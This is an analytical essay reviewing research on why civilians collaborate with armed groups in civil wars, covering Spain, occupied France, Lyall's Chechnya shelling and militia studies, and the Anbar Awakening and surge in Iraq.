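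He describes a sequence in which insurgents first take a village, by force or because people there favour them, and the villagers collaborate with them. The army then counterattacks and drives the insurgents out by purely military means. The villagers now collaborate with the army, even if they would rather have kept the insurgents. If the army stays long enough, some villagers may come to prefer it.

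The counterattack is the step that matters for causation, because if people start helping an army only after it has fought its way in, their help cannot be the reason it is there. The anti-communist villagers in the Peloponnese who gave in to the guerrillas and later informed for the army fit this sequence. A French general reported a similar shift in Algeria in 1959, writing that after an operation had broken up the rebel bands, the population had "begun a clear move back toward our side". But he was describing his own army's success, and he added that the shift could still be reversed.

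Kalyvas thinks grievances can matter. Thousands of Mozambicans joined RENAMO because they hated the new villages the government had created, but only after the insurgents had established control and shut the army out. People in Tanzania disliked their government's new villages just as much, but no armed group challenged the state there, and they did not rebel. In this comparison, control made collaboration possible, but people's motives were political. This is a weaker claim than that people help whoever rules them in order to stay safe.

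### Geographical loyalty in Spain

The Spanish Civil War began in July 1936, when part of the army rose against the left-wing government of the Republic. The rebels, known as the Nationalists, succeeded in some places and failed in others, often because of what one garrison did, so many Spaniards came under one side or the other by chance. Zaragoza fell to the Nationalists almost at once, even though it was a stronghold of the anarchist unions. According to Kalyvas, people's prewar politics were a poor guide to which side held their area in the first months, with Catalonia and the Basque Country as partial exceptions.

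The historian Michael Seidman uses the term "geographical loyalty" for the widespread tendency to side with whoever dominated one's city or region. Many leftists joined right-wing militias, and many right-wingers joined left-wing ones, because they were on the wrong side of the line and wanted to survive. Their politics therefore cannot explain which militia they joined. Politics still had some influence on which side people ended up on. Some conservative regions, such as Navarre, went to the Nationalists from the start, and some people managed to cross to the side they preferred.

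Nationalist rule also affected whether people took communion. Catholics are required to take it around Easter, and in one town the number who failed to do so fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937, after the Nationalists had taken over. The Nationalists presented their war as a defence of the Church, so staying away had become dangerous. Some of the other 244 may have fled, died or gone to the front, and a few may have rediscovered their faith, but it is hard to believe that most of them rediscovered it within a year.

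It is less clear whether control eventually changes what people want, the last step in Kalyvas's sequence. He compares this change to the Reformation, when whole populations became Protestant or Catholic because their ruler had. A case from Italy suggests that control can also have the opposite effect. During the Second World War, Germany took direct control of some parts of northern Italy and left the rest under Fascist rule. *The Political Legacy of Nazi Annexation* (Cannella, Makarin and Pique, 2021) compares places on either side of the boundary, much of which cut through regions with a shared history. Places under direct German control suffered harsher persecution and, after the war, gave more support to radical opposition on both the left and the right. German rule there lasted less than two years, so the case is weak evidence about what a milder ruler might achieve in a generation.

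### Killing behind the Spanish lines

Spain also provides some of the best evidence that control alone does not decide how far civilians collaborate. Republicans controlled La Cerdanya, a district of northern Catalonia on the French border, for almost the entire war. In *Rivalry and Revenge*, Balcells compares towns and villages there. Until May 1937 the same anarchist militiamen, led by Antonio Martín, patrolled all of them. They executed more than 30 people in Puigcerdà, the main town, and three in Bellver, the next largest. They killed four of the 200 inhabitants of Das, and nobody in Llívia, a village of similar size.

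There was no fighting in the district, and the Nationalist army was absent. Control and the killers were the same everywhere, so neither can explain the difference. Balcells explains it by how much help the militiamen got. In Puigcerdà, local politicians told them where to find right-wingers, and council members personally arrested some of the victims. In Bellver, the local authorities stood up to them.

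The left had won the February 1936 national election narrowly in Puigcerdà but was much more dominant in Bellver. Balcells found that early killings behind the lines were worst where left and right had been evenly matched at the polls. She argues that local leaders were thinking about who would run the town after the war. Where support was almost evenly divided, killing some opponents could tip the balance. A side with overwhelming support did not need to kill anyone, and a small minority could not have changed the balance without unacceptable consequences.

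The four places in La Cerdanya illustrate the argument but don't test it well. Puigcerdà was larger than Bellver and, as the main town, probably had more priests, landowners and officials for anarchists to kill. Das had four deaths among 200 people, or 2 percent, so it may well have had the highest death rate of the four.

Kalyvas's model predicts few selective killings where one side is in total control, because nobody there can easily defect. The thousands of deaths in quiet parts of Spain are weaker evidence against the model than they may seem, because he designed it for irregular wars and the war in Spain had front lines. Someone who denounces a neighbour far behind a front line has little reason to fear that the other side will soon come for them. Armed groups in Spain also had less need for secret information, because many people had made their politics public before the war.

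Balcells agrees with Kalyvas that once fighting starts, people have good reason to act as if they support whoever controls them. In her account, armed groups knew this, so they judged people by their prewar politics. They saw known opponents as a threat even in peaceful areas, because those people might pass information to the enemy or organise resistance.

She also expects local politics to matter less near the front, where supporters of the ruling side help hunt down defectors however the village voted, which is closer to Kalyvas's view. When territory changed hands, revenge mattered more, and local people gave the Nationalists more help where the left had killed more. In Spain, then, control largely determined which side people could openly help, and elections and earlier killings influenced how eagerly they helped.

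### The line across France

France seemed to offer a cleaner test. After the French defeat in 1940, Germany occupied the north and the Atlantic coast and left the rest to Marshal Philippe Pétain's government at Vichy. A demarcation line separated the two zones. In *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, Ferwerda and Miller (2014) treated the exact position of the line as arbitrary. They used a regression discontinuity design, as Dell and Querubin did when they compared hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold.

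They concluded that there was significantly less resistance where the Germans had handed authority to Vichy. They attributed this to co-optation, arguing that French groups given a share in governing were less likely to resist, and that violent resistance was greater in areas dominated by groups that Vichy excluded. If they were right, resistance depended on who governed for the occupier as well as on how firmly the occupier held the area.

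Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, replied that the line was not arbitrary. Three days before the armistice talks, Hitler met his senior generals, and Alfred Jodl drew a proposed line on a map. He took care to keep two connections on the German side, one across central France from Belfort to Nantes and the other south from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border. Kocher and Monteiro show that these were almost certainly railways. Near the line, the German side had 2.5 to 4 times as much multiple-track railway as the Vichy side.

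The Resistance also attacked railways more often than any other target. In the four departments that Ferwerda and Miller studied, only 17 percent of communes (the smallest units of local government) had a double-track railway running through them, but 78 percent of the sabotage happened in those communes. The next table uses their sabotage counts for communes within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line, excluding those the line crossed.

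| Communes | Average number of sabotage attacks, German side | Average number of sabotage attacks, Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| With a double-track railway (139) | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Without one (571) | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Railways made a very large difference to the amount of sabotage, while the zone made almost none. The German side had more sabotage because it had more railways worth attacking. As with the forested hills, one factor influenced both where the Germans wanted direct control and where the Resistance struck.

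Another difficulty is that the Germans had abolished the line by early 1943, and only 32 of the 686 fully dated sabotage attacks took place before then. More than half the resistance events in the data came after the Allied landings in June 1944, when the Allies wanted the railways cut. By that time a saboteur from the old Vichy zone could easily travel a few kilometres to blow up a track on the German side. The location of an attack is therefore weak evidence of where the attackers lived or who had sheltered them.

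In reply, Ferwerda and Miller argued in a 2015 paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines*, that German commanders and later negotiators had moved the line locally for many reasons, and that most resistance groups had local roots. They also adjusted for the length of all railway track, counting double track twice, and still found more railway sabotage on the German side.

Kocher and Monteiro object that this treats a minor branch line as half as important as a trunk line, when the Germans hardly needed the branch line. They also point out that important roads, larger towns and the munitions works at Le Creusot lay along or near the main railways. Adjusting for track cannot remove all those differences. When Ferwerda and Miller looked only at sabotage per kilometre of multiple-track railway, they found no statistically significant difference between the zones.

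In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro make a convincing case against the design, but they do not show that the form of rule made no difference. In their data, only 27 communes within five kilometres of the line had a double-track railway. Before the Allied landings, these communes averaged 1.5 acts of sabotage on the German side and 0.18 on the Vichy side. That gap could be chance, but with so few communes the test could easily miss a real effect. They also argue that a natural experiment is only as reliable as the historical research behind it, and in this case the strongest evidence against the design came from records of one meeting with Hitler rather than from statistics.

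### Why some French people collaborated

The argument over the line concerned resistance, but there is also evidence about collaboration from the Milice, a Vichy paramilitary force that hunted Jews and members of the Resistance. The historian Paul Jankowski used court records to work out why men had joined it. According to Kalyvas's summary of his figures, between a quarter and a third joined to avoid being sent to Germany as forced labourers, some of them on the day their summons arrived. About 10 percent wanted jobs or privileges, 5 percent gave in to pressure from family or friends, and only about 5 percent joined from conviction. The rest had several reasons.

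One of these men said he joined "because it was simpler for me", since he could stay near his family and his work. Joining the Resistance would have meant leaving for an unknown band of fighters and risking reprisals against his relatives. Kalyvas adds that young men avoiding forced labour were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city, and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside.

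The 5 percent figure is probably too low. Men on trial for collaboration had good reason to say they had acted from fear rather than belief in the cause, and some of those with several motives may also have acted partly from conviction. But a court would have had less reason to overlook real fanatics than the accused had to hide their beliefs, and conviction could be the main motive only if a great many of the men had lied.

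Some prewar loyalties affected who collaborated. During the First World War, French regiments rotated through the battle of Verdun, and some served there under Pétain. Economists later found that the home towns of the regiments that served under him produced 7 percent more active Nazi collaborators per head than other towns. The blog post *Heroes and Villains* (2024) discusses the controversy over this study and its statistical problems. Even if the estimate is right, an extra 7 percent would leave most collaboration unexplained.

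Nationalism does not explain collaboration either. Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, point out that some French nationalists collaborated while others resisted. They argue that right-wing nationalists expected Germany to win the war and saw collaboration as a way to crush the French left, which they blamed for France's defeat. In this account, German power and a political conflict that predated the occupation both mattered.

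Monteiro and Kocher, in *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, report some early support for this view. They built a database from about 160,000 file cards compiled by French historians. One preliminary finding is that both German repression and French resistance varied with the number of political extremists, left and right, in each locality. As in Spain, old divisions seem to have affected how people used the opportunities that control gave them.

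### Communities that influence who controls them

Michael Rubin (2020) argues in *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, a study of the communist insurgency in the Philippines, that a community's capacity for collective action also helps determine whether rebels control it. Civilians who can agree on a decision and keep to it may be able to bargain with an armed group or make themselves too difficult to rule, as some Colombian villages have tried to do.

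If well-organised villages tend both to avoid rebel control and to give rebels less help, a researcher who ignores organisation will attribute some of its effect on collaboration to control. Armed groups can also change how organised a village is, because they often kill or recruit the people who hold a community together. A convincing test would therefore need to measure organisation before the armed group arrived.

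Researchers have also looked for measures of control that do not depend on an officer's or a historian's judgement. Therese Anders (2020), in *Territorial Control in Civil Wars*, estimates control from rebel tactics. She reasons that rebels rely more on terrorism where the government is strong and fight more openly where they are strong themselves. A statistical model can infer who controls an area from the mix of attacks there, including in places that nobody rated during the war.

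This method does not use civilian behaviour, so researchers could use it to study whether collaboration follows control. It is less suitable for testing Kalyvas's predictions about killing because it relies on violence to estimate control. Distance from the nearest garrison or paved road depends on neither civilian behaviour nor violence, but it shows which side could easily reach a village, and that side may not be the one that rules it.

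## Chechnya: shelling, and Chechens who fought for Russia

Researchers can use counts of rebel attacks to estimate who controls a village and to study what happens after an army fires on it. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) studies the effects of such fire in Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in southern Russia whose separatists had fought a war against Moscow from 1994 to 1996. A second war began in 1999, when two Islamist commanders led their fighters from Chechnya into neighbouring Dagestan and the Russian army returned. By spring 2000 the insurgents had switched from open battle to ambushes and mines, and the war was tying down nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers in a territory about the size of New Jersey.

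Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell in villages after Russian artillery shelled them. Most scholars would have expected attacks to rise. Kalyvas's 2006 book cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which violence against whole communities provoked more resistance, and American bombing did the same in South Vietnam.

Lyall argues that much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Armies often attack places where insurgents are already active, so later insurgent attacks there may not be a response to the army's violence. Researchers also interview people who became insurgents after losing a relative, but rarely those who lost one and stayed at home. Simple counts can mislead too. After German tanks razed the Russian village of Liakhovo in the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74, but this was because the partisans had split up existing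 bands that had become dangerously large.

### Why the shelling was close to random

To avoid these problems, Lyall needed violence that had little to do with what the insurgents were doing. He studied 159 artillery strikes on or near villages and towns between June 2000 and December 2005. The strikes killed at least 265 people and wounded 368. All the shells came from two Russian bases, Shali and Khankala.

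Shali accounted for 71 percent of the shelling. Its main task was harassment and interdiction fire, which means shelling on random days and for varying lengths of time, without any sign of the enemy, so that insurgents never know when it is safe to move. Drunkenness and accidents caused most of the shelling at Khankala. One Russian commander said that soldiers would "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells, claim combat pay". Prosecutors charged some soldiers with firing artillery while drunk.

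A writer on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubted that harassing fire is random. The doubt is reasonable, because an officer who wants to make movement dangerous has to decide which paths and villages insurgents are likely to use. Lyall compared the 73 shelled places with the 74 others in range of the guns on eight characteristics, including population, poverty, altitude and the presence of a Russian garrison. None predicted shelling much better than chance. The best predictor, altitude, scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

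The gunners might still have known something about a village that these characteristics did not capture. Lyall therefore matched each strike with a similar village that the Russians had not shelled, using the same eight characteristics plus the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in each place over the previous 90 days. In a sweep, soldiers surround a village, check identities and search houses for insurgents.

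On 5 June 2005 the Russians shelled Sharo-Argun, a poor mountain village of 540 people. Lyall matched it with Guni, an equally poor village of 710. Neither had a garrison, both were in districts linked to the same rebel commander, and neither had seen an attack or a sweep in the previous 90 days. Lyall then compared the change in the number of attacks in each village over the next 90 days. If attacks were falling across Chechnya anyway, they should have fallen in both.

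| Places | Average insurgent attacks, 90 days before | Average insurgent attacks, 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Matched, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |
| Neighbours of shelled places | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Neighbours of matched places | 1.72 | 1.62 |

Attacks fell by 0.61 in the shelled places and by 0.10 in the places matched to them. The difference of 0.51 is 24 percent of the earlier rate in the shelled places. Over all the strikes, Lyall's best estimate is 81 fewer attacks, with an uncertainty range of 28 to 136. Leaving out Grozny, the capital, changed the result little. He found no sign that deadlier strikes provoked more retaliation. If anything, attacks fell after strikes that killed or wounded people.

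Lyall calculates that the attacks that did not happen would have killed about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen. The shelling killed at least 265 people. He calls such violence morally abhorrent and says it is rightly regarded as a war crime.

All the places in the study were within range of the same guns, so people in the unshelled ones also lived with the threat. If the shelling frightened or angered people throughout the area, it would have changed both groups, and the comparison would have missed that effect despite the matching. The result is therefore about the effect of being hit, and cannot show whether Russia would have faced fewer attacks if it had never shelled villages.

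### Why attacks fell

Kalyvas's theory allows for a result like this, because it predicts a backlash only where the rival side can protect civilians. The Chechen insurgents became less and less able to do so. An estimated 10,000 to 12,000 fighters resisted the Russians at the start, and a local human rights observer told Lyall that only 500 to 750 remained active by 2005. Kalyvas (2004), in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, also expects indiscriminate violence to be more common when one side is much stronger than the other, because it takes fewer resources than finding out who has done what.

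A lack of protectors can explain why attacks did not rise, but does not easily explain why they fell. If researchers decide that insurgents were too weak to protect anyone only after learning that shelling reduced attacks, no result could count against the theory. A fairer test would compare the strikes of 2000, when there were thousands of insurgents, with those of 2005, but Lyall's main estimates combine all the years. He also points out that Russian violence may have partly caused the insurgents' weakness.

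One of Lyall's own two explanations is that very heavy violence can deprive insurgents of food, taxes and places to hide by driving people out. His main example is the Vietnamese province of Dinh Tuong, where a Vietcong official described frightened people moving to government camps and the insurgents' safe areas shrinking. The recorded strikes in Chechnya were probably too few to do this, averaging fewer than 30 a year across 147 places.

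Smaller amounts of violence can turn people against the insurgents whose presence seems to have brought the shells. Villagers may ask fighters to leave or to attack somewhere else, and fighters who depend on them for food may have to agree. People in several other wars have done this, but Lyall has little direct evidence of it from Chechnya. The petitions he mentions from Chechen villages asked the Russian authorities to stop firing. He admits that a full test would need detailed records of who joined the insurgents and where they went.

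A simpler possible explanation is that shelling made movement more dangerous, as the Russians intended. Unexploded shells made some forests so dangerous that aid organisations had to bring firewood to four heavily wooded districts. Insurgents who could not move safely would have attacked less often, whatever the villagers thought of them.

Another possible explanation is that villagers became informers. In an unpublished paper that Kalyvas discusses, Douglass argued that the threat of random violence can push civilians to inform for an army, which can then target particular people. Communities in South Vietnam that gave more information suffered less indiscriminate violence. If something similar happened in Chechnya, Kalyvas would be right that people want safety but wrong about where they look for it, but counts of attacks cannot show whether any villager informed.

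### Attacks elsewhere and later

The shelling might also have led insurgents to attack elsewhere. Lyall looked at villages within five kilometres of the shelled and matched places and found that attacks changed almost identically in both groups, as the table shows. Most Chechen insurgents organised by village and rarely joined raids in other districts, so any attacks that moved would probably have stayed nearby. But the test would have missed a man from a shelled village who went to fight in Dagestan or joined a bombing in Moscow.

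Lyall chose 90 days because the longer the period, the more likely other events are to affect the result. He also checked whether grievances might take longer to produce attacks, and found that the first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks and that almost none came after the 75th day. One test put the risk of a first attack 30 percent lower in shelled places than in their matches, but another found that the difference could be due to chance. Neither test can detect a boy who loses his father to a shell and joins the insurgents four years later. Lyall warns against using the result to judge how shelling affected the outcome of the war.

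Researchers using detailed records of the war in Afghanistan found that insurgent violence increased over the long run in areas where foreign troops had caused civilian casualties. They interpreted the increase as revenge. If this also happened in Chechnya, a study that stopped after 90 days could have recorded only the lull. But the two wars differed, including in how well the insurgents could recruit and protect people.

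Later fieldwork in Chechen villages distinguished random violence from violence that punishes a village for something that happened there, and the two could have different effects. A family may blame a stray shell on a drunken gun crew, but it knows why soldiers burned its house after an ambush. Punishment also gives local fighters a reason to carry out later ambushes away from their own villages. Lyall's findings apply mainly to random shelling, so they are weak evidence about the effects of reprisals, which were also common in the war.

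Many other studies have found that indiscriminate violence harms the side that uses it, and fewer have found benefits. Siroky and Dzutsati, who also studied the insurgency in the North Caucasus, write that scholars and strategists generally agree that selective violence works better. Lyall's shelling results are compatible with that view, because he compared shelling a village with leaving it alone, not with finding and arresting the insurgents who lived there.

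### How former rebels came to fight for Russia

Russia needed Chechens to find those insurgents, because its own soldiers had few informants and often could not tell insurgents from civilians. In June 2000 Moscow put Akhmad Kadyrov in charge of Chechnya. He had fought for independence and served as the separatists' chief mufti, or senior Muslim cleric, before changing sides. His armed followers, known as the Kadyrovtsy, became a militia that hunted insurgents, and from 2003 the authorities gradually brought them into the Chechen interior ministry. After Kadyrov was assassinated in 2004, his son Ramzan took over these forces.

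In Good Authority's *Ethnic Identity and Insurgent Violence* (2010), a post on a political science site, Lyall wrote that some 20,000 men had defected to the Russian side out of a mixture of "disillusionment, greed, and intimidation". At the start of the second war, 10,000 to 12,000 people had resisted the Russians, so unless the insurgents replaced most of their fighters more than once, many of the 20,000 cannot have been active insurgents in that war. Some may have fought only in the first war, since Islam Perspectives' *Russian Strategy In Comparative and Historical Perspective* suggests that Kadyrov's militia drew in veterans of that war. Others may never have fought for either side.

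Moscow paid large subsidies to the Kadyrovs, and militia service protected former rebels from the people hunting them. The militia also pressured insurgents to surrender by kidnapping and torturing their relatives and burning their homes. A fighter whose brother was held by the militia had a strong reason to surrender even if he still wanted independence.

Chechens who joined the Russian side increasingly served a Chechen ruler, Ramzan Kadyrov. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) reported that by then he controlled almost all the armed men in Chechnya, its oil revenue and the flights in and out of Grozny's airport. He had more power there than any of the three pro-independence presidents had held. His forces were loyal mainly to his family, so their service to Russia is weak evidence that they had come to support Russian rule.

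### Chechen and Russian sweeps compared

Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared sweeps by pro-Russian Chechen units with similar sweeps by Russian units between 2000 and 2005. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 percent after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. According to the publisher's summary, attacks rose by 7 percent after Russian sweeps, and insurgents retaliated sooner. The best-known Chechen units, the Vostok and Zapad battalions, typically sent several hundred men for three to five days.

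Lyall argues that neither different tactics nor solidarity among Chechens can easily explain the gap. Solidarity might have reduced attacks without anyone being afraid, if insurgents were unwilling to shoot other Chechens. He prefers the explanation that Chechen soldiers belonged to the same dense networks of family and neighbours as the people they searched. They could find out who was an insurgent, and could make believable threats because they knew where his relatives lived. He calls the evidence for this tentative.

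The militia's threats do not fit neatly into Kalyvas's categories. Taking a fighter's sister hostage is indiscriminate in the sense that she is a victim because of her family, not because of anything she did. But the militia chooses her because of what one identified man has done, and he can affect what happens to her by giving up. Unlike random shelling, this gives him the kind of choice that makes selective violence effective.

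The explanation also depends on how commanders chose which unit to send. If they sent Chechen units mainly to villages where those units already had relatives and informers, some of the 40 percent would come from the choice of village. Matching similar sweeps reduces this problem but may not account for contacts that nobody recorded.

Lyall adds that Chechen units may have done better because many of their members had been insurgents. If so, their advantage came from knowing the rebels' hiding places, habits and friends, and a Chechen who had never been an insurgent would have been much less useful. Barrancabermeja gives some support to this idea. Kalyvas notes that the paramilitaries there got their intelligence mainly from guerrilla defectors, and they had no ethnic advantage over the guerrillas. In Chechnya, it is hard to separate the effect of insurgent experience from that of ethnicity,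 because the former insurgents were also Chechens.

The Chechen units were successful, but Lyall wrote after the March 2010 suicide bombings on the Moscow metro that the militia's brutality had created new grievances and kept a trickle of recruits going into the forests each summer. The remaining insurgents had moved into Ingushetia and Dagestan, and their leader, Doku Umarov, had returned to suicide bombing partly because he had lost so much ground in Chechnya.

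### Identity and allegiance

Kalyvas defines ethnic defection as joining an armed organisation that fights against the national aims of one's own ethnic group. In his 2008 article *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, he argues that it is most likely when the incumbent is willing to recruit from the rebellious group and controls enough territory to do so. According to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and conflict, researchers should study armed organisations without assuming that they represent whole ethnic groups. GSDRC adds that people's goals can change during a war, and that war can shape their identities as well as be shaped by them.

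Lyall's article on shelling describes how Chechnya's two Sufi brotherhoods reversed their positions on Russia during the 1800s. In the first half of the century the Naqshbandi led the resistance. The Qadiri, whose teachings had circulated in Chechnya since the 1840s, preached peaceful coexistence and gained ground after the Naqshbandi's most famous leader, Imam Shamil, surrendered in 1859. The reversal began when Russia repressed leading Qadiri in the 1870s. By the 1890s most resistance came from the Qadiri, and the Naqshbandi favoured working with the Russians. Religious identity mattered in both periods, but it did not determine which side a brotherhood took.

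The order of events after 1999 also fits Kalyvas's argument. The Russian army held the main towns by spring 2000, before Moscow appointed Kadyrov and before his militia grew. But the militia then strengthened Russian control in the countryside, so later recruitment was partly a cause of control as well as a result.

Staniland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, identifies a different cause of ethnic defection, arguing that insurgents sometimes join the state because rival insurgent factions are killing them. He developed the idea from Iraq and examined it in Kashmir and Sri Lanka. It may also apply to Chechnya, where nationalists and Islamists were bitterly divided. But the division alone does not show that killings between them drove men to join Kadyrov.

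Defection reveals less about identity when people defect out of fear for their relatives. A man who joins the militia to get his sister released is responding to what Kadyrov's men can do to her, and he may feel as Chechen as before. Control can explain his choice, but researchers can't tell which side he preferred just from which side he fought on. The same fear can also keep people from defecting if insurgents can reach the families they leave behind.

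Ethnic defection also requires a state that will accept the people who defect. A group that the state intends to expel or kill has little to gain from collaborating, even where the state has full control. In February 1944 the Soviet government deported almost the entire Chechen population to Central Asia, including Communist Party members. It also discharged Chechen soldiers from the Red Army and exiled them, even those who had served loyally. In 2000, by contrast, Moscow wanted to keep Chechnya inside Russia with its population in place, and it needed Chechens to help.

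## Iraq: the Sunni tribes that turned on al-Qaeda

Between autumn 2006 and the end of 2007, Sunni tribes and insurgent groups that had fought the American army began to fight alongside it against al-Qaeda in Iraq. They changed sides faster and in larger numbers than the Chechen militia, which Russia built around one family over several years.

An American-led coalition overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. Sunni Arabs, a minority who had held most of the power under Saddam, fought the coalition and a new government that parties from the Shia majority came to dominate. The coalition and the government were the incumbents, and the insurgents were a loose collection of Sunni groups, of which al-Qaeda in Iraq was the most ruthless. Anbar, the desert province west of Baghdad, was almost entirely Sunni and among the most violent parts of the country. In August 2006, Marine intelligence staff in Anbar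 judged that coalition and Iraqi forces could no longer defeat the insurgency there. By mid-2007, American troops were working with tribal fighters in every major city in the province.

### Quarrels with al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda and the tribes began as allies against the Americans, but al-Qaeda also wanted to rule. It took over income from smuggling across the Syrian border, which some tribes depended on, and killed elders who opposed it. Tribal leaders also complained that its fighters demanded their daughters in marriage.

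Most of these complaints reached outsiders through American officers, after the tribes had changed sides. A sheikh who wanted American weapons had more reason to talk about murdered relatives than about lost smuggling profits. The quarrels were real, but the accounts are weak evidence of which one mattered most.

### Four attempts to break away

The tribes had acted on these grievances before 2006. *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012) describes four earlier attempts to break with al-Qaeda, drawing mostly on interviews with coalition officers. The table compares them with the movement that succeeded, which became known as the Anbar Awakening.

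| Movement | Began | American help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albu Nimr tribe | Early 2004 | About a dozen Special Forces soldiers | Al-Qaeda killed many tribesmen and the alliance collapsed |
| Hamza Brigade, mainly the Albu Mahal tribe, in al-Qaim | Spring 2005 | Very little | Al-Qaeda drove it out of al-Qaim by September |
| Desert Protectors, in al-Qaim | Autumn 2005 | Training, equipment and a large American operation | Largely disbanded after the coalition insisted that members serve elsewhere |
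| Anbar People's Council | November 2005 | Places in the police for its recruits, but no protection for its leaders | Disbanded by the end of January 2006 |
| Albu Risha tribe and allies, in Ramadi | Autumn 2006 | Protection by American troops | Spread across central and western Iraq |

Seventeen tribal elders backed the People's Council, which had a wider following than the Albu Risha had when they began. Many of its members were insurgents from the 1920s Brigade, a Sunni group. In January 2006 al-Qaeda bombed a police station during a recruitment drive, killing seventy people, and by the end of the month it had killed almost half of the founding elders.

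That autumn Sheikh Sattar, of the Albu Risha, agreed to help an American colonel in Ramadi, Sean MacFarland, in exchange for protection. Al-Qaeda attacked this movement too, and a bomb killed Sattar in 2007. But the movement survived, and other commanders copied the arrangement. The United States paid local fighters about $300 a month each and called them the Sons of Iraq. By the end of 2007 there were about 100,000, many of them former insurgents.

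### Whether protection made the difference

The tribes already had grievances when the People's Council collapsed, so grievances alone cannot explain why Sattar's movement survived. Kalyvas would point to shielding, in which the side in control protects its collaborators from reprisals.

The events in al-Qaim are the best test, because the Albu Mahal fought the same enemy in the same town twice in one year. Their first revolt began in the spring with almost no American help, and al-Qaeda had driven them out by September. In November, American troops cleared the town and the tribe helped to hold it. Biddle and colleagues count the Desert Protectors as a failure because the force broke up. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who had worked in Anbar, point out in a reply that its members joined the local police and that al-Qaeda never recovered in the area. American protection would explain why the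 second attempt succeeded after the first had failed, and one Marine battalion was enough to provide it.

The comparison between the People's Council and the Awakening is less clear-cut, because other conditions had also changed by autumn 2006. Al-Qaeda's killing of the elders had given the tribes a new grievance. After the bombing of a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006, Shia militias were also driving Sunnis out of much of Baghdad, which gave Sunnis a second enemy and another reason to want an alliance with the Americans. Lindsay and Long add that the council does not seem to have asked the Americans for help.

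The failed revolts also count against the simplest version of the control explanation. People who only wanted to stay safe would have waited for the Americans to arrive in force, but the Albu Nimr and the Hamza Brigade turned on al-Qaeda while it could still kill them. The revolts began because of tribal interests and anger, but whether they lasted depended on protection.

The tribes did not come to support the Iraqi government either. They made their contracts with American soldiers, and many of their leaders asked American commanders to keep Iraqi troops out of their areas. Biddle and colleagues conclude that the tribes needed combat power far more than schools or better administration.

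### The troop increase, the tribes or both

Violence fell across Iraq at about the same time. Civilian deaths dropped from more than 1,700 in May 2007 to around 500 in December. Many credited the "surge", a reinforcement of about 30,000 American troops that President George W. Bush announced in January 2007. The new commander, David Petraeus, also moved soldiers out of large bases into small posts among the population. Others credited the Awakening, and a third group argued that violence fell because Sunnis and Shia had finished separating.

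Biddle and colleagues tested these explanations with 193,264 coalition reports of violent incidents and interviews with seventy coalition officers. They reject separation as the main cause of the fall in violence. Anbar had almost no Shia for Sunnis to be separated from, yet much of the violence happened there. In Baghdad, the main Shia militia, Muqtada al-Sadr's Mahdi Army, drove Sunnis out of mixed neighbourhoods and then used those neighbourhoods as bases for attacking wholly Sunni ones, many of which remained when the violence fell.

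To separate the effects of the surge and the Awakening, they looked at 38 areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had started work. They measured each month's incidents as a percentage of the area's worst month, then compared the trend in the three months before the Sons of Iraq started with the trend in the three months after.

| Areas | Number | Areas where the trend improved | Average monthly change before | Average monthly change after |
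|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38 | 24 | −2.5 points | −5.8 points |
| Baghdad and Anbar | 24 | 17 | −1.9 points | −7.0 points |
| Violence at least half its peak | 15 | 14 | +6.9 points | −10.9 points |

They estimate that if violence had kept falling at the earlier rate, it would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the last extra brigade left in July 2008. They conclude that the surge and the Awakening depended on each other. American troops protected the tribes' fighters, and the fighters told the troops who the remaining insurgents were and where they hid their bombs.

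The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because violence that is rising and near its peak has to fall eventually, and in 2007 it was falling in most of Iraq. If commanders hired local fighters when violence was at its worst, it would probably have fallen in some places anyway. Biddle and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked many other time periods. That rules out some accidents of timing, but not the possibility that commanders hired fighters when violence was about to fall.

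Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues make a related objection in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013). They argue that in eight of the 24 supporting areas, violence was already falling and did not drop sharply when the Sons of Iraq appeared. If those eight no longer count as support, only 42 percent of the areas support the argument. They also note that the sample has no comparison group, because it leaves out places where no such force ever formed.

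They give more credit to a ceasefire that al-Sadr declared at the end of August 2007. Iraq Body Count, which records civilian deaths, counted 2,390 in August and 1,287 in September. But truck bombs had killed several hundred Yazidis, a religious minority in the north, in one day that August, so the ceasefire did not cause all of the fall. The Sons of Iraq were also still expanding that autumn, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Biddle and colleagues think the ceasefire followed from the Awakening, because al-Sadr's militia, the Mahdi Army, lost support once Shia civilians had less to fear from Sunni insurgents.

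Lindsay and Long raise the opposite objection, arguing that Anbar changed before the reinforcements arrived and that the tribes needed American artillery, aircraft, intelligence and money more than extra infantry. The troop figures support them, since the United States had 150,000 to 155,000 troops in Iraq while al-Qaeda was destroying the People's Council, compared with a more usual 135,000 to 140,000 before the surge. Minkov and Tikuisis also find, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, that violence had generally peaked before the surge.

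The study's dates are another weakness. In Muqdadiyah, the coalition announced a successful "neighborhood watch" in March 2007, but Biddle and colleagues date the Sons of Iraq there to February 2008. If other areas also had local allies before anyone called them Sons of Iraq, the comparison starts in the wrong month for those areas.

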